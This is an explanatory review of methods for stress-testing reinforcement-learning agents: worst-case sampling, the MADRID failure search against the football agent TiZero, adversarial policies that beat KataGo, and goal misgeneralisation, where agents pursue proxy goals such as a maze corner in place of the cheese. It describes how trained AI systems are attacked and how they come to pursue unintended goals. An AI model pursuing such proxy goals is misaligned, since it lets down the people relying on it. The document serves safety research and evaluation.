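A ranking is only as informative as the tests chosen to produce it. During training, both the policy and the levels change, whereas a tester freezes the policy's weights and varies only the conditions. A tester also needs a generator to produce different levels than it would for training. Sampling for Learnability (SFL) discards levels that the agent always fails, but these may be the most important levels in the design space for a tester.

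Researchers build test levels by hand, draw large random samples, or actively search for levels on which the agent fails.

### Levels built by hand

A small set of hand-made levels takes little compute to run and is easy to interpret. The designer can include a labyrinth because people recognise it as a navigation problem, even if a random generator would almost never produce one. Rutherford and colleagues accept that such levels show how an agent handles tasks that matter to people, but they object that the choice of levels is arbitrary and that a good score does not establish robustness to the worst solvable levels.

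The average also depends heavily on each level. In a set of 12 mazes, replacing one the agent always solves with one it never solves lowers the average by about 8 percentage points.

Standard test levels can also become less reliable with reuse. Rutherford and colleagues took their hand-designed MiniGrid mazes from earlier work. If researchers keep choosing methods by their scores on the same mazes, they may select methods that suit those mazes particularly well, even though no agent trained on them.

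### The worst part of a random sample

A large random sample doesn't depend on anybody's taste in mazes, but its average can hide rare failures. Rutherford and colleagues therefore report the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst fraction of cases. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Run the frozen agent for ten episodes on each.
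3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on the selected levels, and report its average success in this second run.

If p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_N are the true success rates on N levels, and k is α% of N, then

CVaR = (p₁ + … + p_k)/k

This is the success rate on the worst level in the sample when k is 1, and the ordinary average when k is N. The next table uses invented success rates on ten levels.

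| | Success rates | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 on eight levels, 0.4 and 0.2 on the others | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Agent B | 0.8 on every level | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent C | 0.9 on nine levels, 0.1 on the other | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Agent A has the best average, and agent B does best on both the worst 10% and the worst 20% of levels. Agent C ranks below A on the worst 10% but above it on the worst 20%, because C does very badly on one level and A does fairly badly on two. Rutherford and colleagues report results for a range of values of α, which makes such reversals visible.

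The second run in step 4 corrects for bad luck. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every level. It will fail at least four of its ten episodes on about 1.3% of the levels by chance alone, so its success rate on the worst 1% would appear to be about 58%. Running the agent again on those levels brings the estimate back to around 90%.

Each agent has its own worst levels, so two agents' figures may come from different mazes. Rutherford and colleagues also compare methods on the same levels by counting how many levels one method solves x% of the time and another solves y% of the time. A method with the better average can still do worse on hundreds of individual levels, which these counts would show.

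Even a few impossible levels would distort the CVaR. If 0.5% of the sampled levels were impossible, they would make up half of the worst 1%, and no agent could score above 0.5 on that 1%. A path search can rule out impossible levels for one robot. In the tests with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues checked each robot's path separately. Such a check could accept a level where two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other.

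The result also depends on the distribution of levels. SFL's lead on the worst MiniGrid mazes largely disappeared when Rutherford and colleagues limited the mazes to 30 walls instead of 60. In JaxNav, where steering is difficult even with few obstacles, SFL kept its lead when they halved the maximum share of the map that walls could fill.

Finally, a random sample misses most of the levels that its generator rarely produces. If one level in a million has some feature, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a level. If a tester finds no level in that sample that the agent always fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that such levels make up less than 0.03% of the distribution. That bound may be enough for an agent that meets levels at random, but not for one whose opponent can choose the conditions.

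### How MADRID searches for failures

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a trained agent plays badly. They applied it to TiZero, which plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on many machines and beaten earlier learning methods by a large margin. It controls the ten outfield players, and the game's own software controls the goalkeeper.

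A level here is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play lasts until a team scores, or for at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

MADRID uses quality-diversity search, a relative of the search in POET that keeps the best example found in each of many categories. The categories come from dividing the pitch into 160 zones according to where the ball starts. Each zone has a separate entry for each of 51 reference policies, which provide the standard of comparison. Of these, 48 are copies of TiZero saved during its training and three are scripted bots of different strengths. The archive therefore has room for 8,160 levels. The search works as follows:

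1. Fill some of the archive with random positions.
2. Choose a stored position and its reference policy, and shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Estimate TiZero's regret on the new position.
4. Find the entry for the ball's new zone and the same reference policy. Store the position there if the entry is empty or holds a position with lower regret.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Let V(X, Y) be the average result for team X when it plays team Y from the given position, where scoring counts as 1, conceding as −1 and no goal as 0. With TiZero as T and the reference policy as R, the estimated regret is

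V(R, T) − V(T, T)

Both terms use TiZero as the opponent, so the estimate measures how much better the reference policy does in TiZero's place. Samvelyan and colleagues averaged the results of four repetitions. If the reference policy scores in three repetitions and the fourth has no goal, its value is 0.75. If TiZero, playing against itself, scores in one, concedes in two and the fourth has no goal, its value is −0.25, and the estimated regret is 1.

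The best possible policy does at least as well as the reference policy, so the expected gap is a lower bound on the true regret. Even a weak reference policy is therefore useful, provided it does better than TiZero somewhere. But a weakness that all 51 reference policies share produces no gap.

With only four repetitions, the regret estimate is also noisy. Suppose TiZero and the reference policy each score half the time from some position and never concede. The true regret relative to that policy is 0, but the estimate will be 0.5 or more about one time in seven. Since the archive keeps the highest estimate for each entry, it tends to accumulate overestimates. Replaying the finished archive and using only the new results would correct for this, as in the CVaR procedure.

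### TiZero's weaknesses

On random positions, the average estimated regret was slightly below zero because TiZero generally played better than the reference policies. A tester looking only at this average would have seen little wrong.

In about 90% of the positions MADRID generated, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policy scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining attempts ended without a goal. By the end of the search, high-regret positions covered the whole pitch. In one of them, the estimated regret was 1.75 out of a possible 2, meaning the reference policy usually scored from a position where TiZero usually conceded.

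Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a version of MADRID that kept the archive but drew every new position at random. It did about as well as the full method at first and then fell behind, because it could not mutate positions where the agent had already done badly. Much of MADRID's advantage therefore comes from mutation.

The researchers then watched the highest-scoring positions and identified 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, which made their shots less accurate. Its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could walk slowly past three of them and score. In other positions, the player with the ball ran back and forth aimlessly, or the whole team ran back to defend while its one attacker had the ball near the opponent's goal.

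The choice of reference policies affected what the search found. Later copies of TiZero generally revealed larger regrets than early ones. The scripted bots were weaker overall, but they passed to better-placed teammates and shot without hesitating, which TiZero often failed to do. Hesitating before a shot was TiZero's most common weakness in the comparisons with the bots. Reference policies from outside the agent's own training can therefore reveal habits that its earlier versions may share.

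### What a developer learns from an archive

Suppose a search for the single worst case returns a position from which TiZero scores an own goal. The developer can't tell whether the mistake depends on that exact arrangement of players or happens whenever the ball is near TiZero's goal. If retraining fixes the own goal, the developer also doesn't know what the next-worst problem is.

In an archive, high regret in many neighbouring zones suggests a general fault, while a single high-regret zone surrounded by low-regret ones suggests a narrow fault or a chance error in the estimate. Each entry also includes a policy that did better from the same position, so the developer can watch the two side by side. After retraining the agent, the developer can replay the archive to check which known faults remain.

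The developer still has to choose the categories. MADRID sorts positions by the ball's two coordinates, but each position has 42 coordinates. If two unrelated mistakes begin with the ball in the same zone, the archive keeps only the one with higher estimated regret. A full archive therefore shows that the search tried every zone, but the search may have missed important arrangements of players within a zone.

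Samvelyan later applied the same kind of search to language models, using prompts instead of football positions, and reports that it helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

### A strong Go program that loses to a weak player

Go is a harder test of whether strong average play implies robustness. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and can capture a group of stones by surrounding it. The best programs play far better than any human, and they learn by playing against themselves, so they train against an opponent that always plays to win.

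In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary played by the normal rules of Go. During training, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

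The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of connected stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. Searching more positions reduces the problem, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

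An amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. Neither results against ordinary strong players nor a random sample of normal games would have revealed the weakness, because players rarely steer the game towards such rings. Once an opponent knows about the weakness, its rarity in normal play no longer protects the program. Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help, and that it worked against several other superhuman programs.

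### Defences that stop only known attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions that show the attack. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training the program against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved program. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original kind caused the weakness.

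They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The middle column gives the amount of search, which is roughly the number of positions the program examined before each move.

| Defence | Search per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
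| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries and their training differed. The 91% result came from an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The other adversaries used variations on the ring that look minor to a human player.

The program with nine rounds of training did beat the adversaries from earlier rounds in almost every game once it had a little time to search. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, notes that this robustness did not carry over to unseen adversaries. A test made up of known attacks would therefore have overstated the program's robustness.

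A developer therefore has to repeat the search after changing an agent, and should report how much effort went into it. "No adversary won after 500 days of computation on one graphics card" is a more useful claim than "the agent is robust", because a reader can judge whether a determined attacker would use more computation. In a nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. They suggest looking for ways to produce varied attacks with less computation, and mention population methods such as PSRO as another possible approach, but did not test either.

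### Conditions the simulator cannot represent

In Go, the rules allow the same moves in training, tests and real matches, so the design space includes the conditions the agent will face in use, and the difficulty is searching it. Most simulators leave out some of those conditions. A JaxNav level, for example, consists of walls, starting positions and goals. If a real building has a glass door that the robot's laser passes through, no arrangement of JaxNav's walls will reproduce the robot driving into it.

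MADRID's football positions have similar limits. Every attempt begins at the start of a match and lasts at most 128 steps, so the search can't find mistakes that take longer to develop. TiZero is also the only opponent. The search can also place players in arrangements that a real match might never produce. Even an own goal from an impossible arrangement matters less than a missed pass from a common one, but the regret score doesn't account for how likely a position is.

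Most evidence that agents cope with conditions outside their training design space comes from modest changes within one simulator. In the experiments described earlier, car-racing agents drove on Formula One tracks that their generator could not have produced, and a one-legged robot was tested with a different mass and friction. These tests changed the shape of the track or the values of physical quantities, but kept the simulator's rules for how cars and robots move.

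The evidence for real robots is indirect. JaxNav's robots have about as much room to manoeuvre as those in the BARN Challenge, a real navigation contest. Rutherford and colleagues also note that another team moved a multi-robot navigation policy from an equally detailed simulator to real machines. They suggest that the same should be possible with JaxNav, but did not try it with their own agents. The other team's success shows that such a transfer can work, but not that the method with the best CVaR in simulation would also be the most reliable on a real robot.

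Developers can check a simulator's coverage by collecting failures from real use and trying to recreate each one. Each failure they can recreate is a starting point for a search like MADRID's. If they can't recreate the collision with the glass door, they have to add transparent walls to the simulator before any search can find related failures.

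## Whether the agent learned the intended goal

An agent can earn a low return on a new level because it has lost its competence and wanders about or gets stuck, or because it still acts capably but pursues a goal the designer didn't intend. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it formally and demonstrates it in modified ProcGen games.

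The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to that location was a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but calls for different behaviour elsewhere. The report distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the developer sets a goal that is already a poor stand-in for the intended one.

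Restoring an agent's competence can make a wrong goal more damaging. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans using a learned model of how its actions change the world. A more accurate model prevents mistakes, but if the agent judges its plans by the wrong goal, the model also makes it better at pursuing that goal.

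### Levels that separate the goal from the proxy

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a 13×13 maze. In almost every training level, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner require the same moves.

They classify levels by whether practice there could discourage the proxy:

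- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns more than C below the best true return.

A maze with the cheese walled off is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies, because every policy earns 0 there.

Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy in advance.

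### Why average return tolerates the proxy

Suppose 1 training level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner. If returns run from 0 to 1, failing all of these levels lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.001.

It would lose just as little through a trivial inefficiency. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.999, so cheese 20 moves away is worth 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. The next table assumes that every shortest route is 20 moves long.

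| | Average shortfall in training | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.00098 | 0.98 |
| Goes to the cheese but wastes one step | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

By average return the two mice are equally good. Their largest regrets differ by a factor of 1,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy and falls more than βC short of the best true return. To prove this, they construct a policy that pursues the proxy on every level and earns a low true return on distinguishing levels. By definition, it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

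The theorem shows that such a policy exists among the nearly optimal ones. A policy that goes to the cheese is among them too, and the theorem doesn't predict which nearly optimal policy training will find.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that question in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They used a simpler version of the task, with the cheese in the corner in about a third of episodes and at a uniformly random position in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and only later went straight to the cheese. So it went through a corner-seeking stage even though the cheese was usually elsewhere.

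Their explanation is that training moves from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret. An agent that rarely sees the cheese outside the corner would gain little by leaving the corner-seeking stage. But Elliott and colleagues kept the distribution of levels fixed, so their experiment doesn't test whether a regret-maximising generator would make the agent leave that stage sooner.

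### Why minimax regret does not

The second theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* concerns policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum possible, when the agent can see the whole level. The agent can then treat each level as a separate problem, so a single policy can be optimal on all of them and the minimum is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, and on any mixture of levels it might meet in use. The corner-seeking mouse, with a regret of 0.98, fails this condition for any ε below 0.98.

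Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels must be within ε of minimax regret. Other training methods may find such a policy, but it will still be within ε of minimax regret.

The proof never uses the proxy, so the guarantee also covers lost competence. It requires far more of training than the average-return theorem does, although both use the symbol ε. An agent can come within 0.001 of the best average return while failing completely on rare levels, but to come within 0.001 of minimax regret it must play almost perfectly on all of those levels too.

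The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. The margin becomes ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret on the levels the agent meets in use. In the earlier example with T-mazes, where the agent must guess which way to turn, the lowest worst-case regret is 1. If the agent meets only ordinary mazes in use, it could have zero regret, so g is 1. Returns in those mazes never exceed 0.9, so the guarantee permits any behaviour in them, including pursuit of a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the refinement by Beukman and colleagues could address this.

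### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three environments, in all of which the agent could see the whole grid.

| | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
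| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, collecting all of them makes sense, but when chests are scarce, the agent wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, also tried shares of 0 and 1, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. All three methods drew random levels with the chosen share of distinguishing levels. ACCEL's edits moved walls and starting positions without turning an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

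They estimated regret in two ways. The first was maximum Monte Carlo, with the predicted return replaced by the current policy's average return. The second also replaced the highest recorded return with the true maximum, computed by graph search. In Keys and Chests, this search compared 21,600 possible collection orders for each level. The exact calculation stands in for a better estimator than those now available.

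Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. When these levels made up 1% of training in Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that went to the cheese, and some methods did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every share above zero.

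At the lowest of those shares, a run of Cheese in the Corner would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million random ones, given the training settings. ACCEL can create variants of each by changing the walls and leaving the cheese in place, while Robust PLR can only replay the originals.

### Other explanations for the gap

Agents that missed the cheese did well on ordinary levels and still reached the corner or the dish on the distinguishing levels, so incompetence probably doesn't explain why they missed it. The evidence is less direct in Keys and Chests, where the only measure of the proxy was how many keys the agent carried.

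The regret-based methods also had more experience. Their runs took about twice as long because scoring levels requires extra play. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore extended domain randomisation from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three runs per setting. At a share of 1 in 1,000, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, they still did worse than most regret-based methods had after 200 million steps.

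Cheese on a Dish favoured the proxy because the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input marked each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Repeating the dish's position made much less difference to the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold for domain randomisation therefore depends on how prominent the proxy is, and doesn't carry over to other tasks.

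Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret failed badly. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer had unreachable cheese at most of the shares tested, compared with 18% of randomly drawn ordinary levels. The agents did poorly even with the cheese in its usual place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a safeguard against goal misgeneralisation. Its success would probably depend on luck early in training. If a mouse that heads for the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, the levels with cheese elsewhere have a learnability of 0. If it reaches the cheese by chance in one attempt out of 20, their learnability is 0.0475, higher than that of an ordinary level it always solves.

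### Where regret-based training still failed

Every regret-based method could fail when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, except that ACCEL with exact regret did not fail at any positive share tested. When there were no distinguishing levels to start with, ACCEL couldn't create any because its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. A version whose edits could put the cheese anywhere learned the intended goal even when it started with none.

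In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from recorded returns. With only three chests in a level, the agent was unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, so the recorded maximum stayed too low and ACCEL underestimated the regret. The estimates therefore gave the generator no basis for favouring distinguishing levels. Robust PLR was less affected by the same biased scores, probably because ACCEL's edits also filled its buffer with copies of the wrong levels.

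For each training setting in Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one agent on 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with better methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents that usually reached it still missed it in particular places.

### When the reward is wrong on rare levels

The argument for regret depends on the training reward favouring the intended goal on distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure in the grid worlds, because the simulator stores the cheese's position.

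Suppose the designer had instead assumed that the cheese is always in the corner and put a sensor there that gives a reward of 1 whenever the mouse arrives. On a level with the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the cheese gets no reward and has a regret of almost 1. A regret-maximising generator would offer that level until the mouse learned to go to the corner, which would train it out of the behaviour the designer wanted.

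Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases, and they suggest that later methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there.

### Ambiguities the design space leaves open

The design space also has to include levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. If the cheese is in the corner on every level, a mouse that seeks the corner has zero regret on all of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an environment where two goals are indistinguishable may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

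Moving the cheese removes only one ambiguity about the goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. That training doesn't determine whether the goal is red things, crosses or only red crosses. The experiment tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

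In about 90% of the object pairs held out from the fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Agents that trained first on one object and then on another often kept a preference for features of the first, and reversing the order could change their final preferences considerably. Two agents with the same final training task can therefore pursue different objects on a new level.

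A generator that varies only the walls and positions could never expose such preferences, however well it maximised regret. The designer would have to add levels with, for example, a red ring and a black cross, and settle what the goal was meant to be by deciding which of them earns the reward.

### Whether stronger generators will help

Even if the distinguishing levels exist and the reward is right, the generator still has to find them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about this in the long run. They argue that more capable AI systems will also make more capable generators, better at finding or constructing rare levels where the agent has high regret.

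The paper's own results partly support this, since ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust method. But in Keys and Chests, the more flexible generator did worse than the simpler one when the regret estimate was biased. Greater capability would help most if it also improved the regret estimate, but it would not correct a mistaken reward.

### Regret and harm

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to measuring performance against the best possible result, because a result can fall short of the best and still be beneficial. They instead measure how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls from a baseline value towards an orthogonal value. The baseline is the value of what would happen with no agent. The orthogonal value is that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and is usually far lower than the baseline.

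Suppose a household robot achieves a return of 2 in one home, where it could achieve 10. In another home, where it could achieve 3, it breaks things and gets −5. Its regret is 8 in both homes, so a generator that maximises regret ranks them equally. If the baseline is 0, however, the robot is useful in the first home and harmful in the second. If the orthogonal value is −100, the robot's return in the second home is 5% of the way from the baseline to that value, so the damage is not catastrophic.

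The objection is much weaker if regret is very small on every level. When the agent can match the baseline by doing nothing, the best possible return is at least the baseline, so if regret is at most ε, the agent's return is at most ε below the baseline. But the trained agents with blind spots had high regret on some levels, and a developer who knew only that couldn't tell whether they would waste an opportunity there or do damage.
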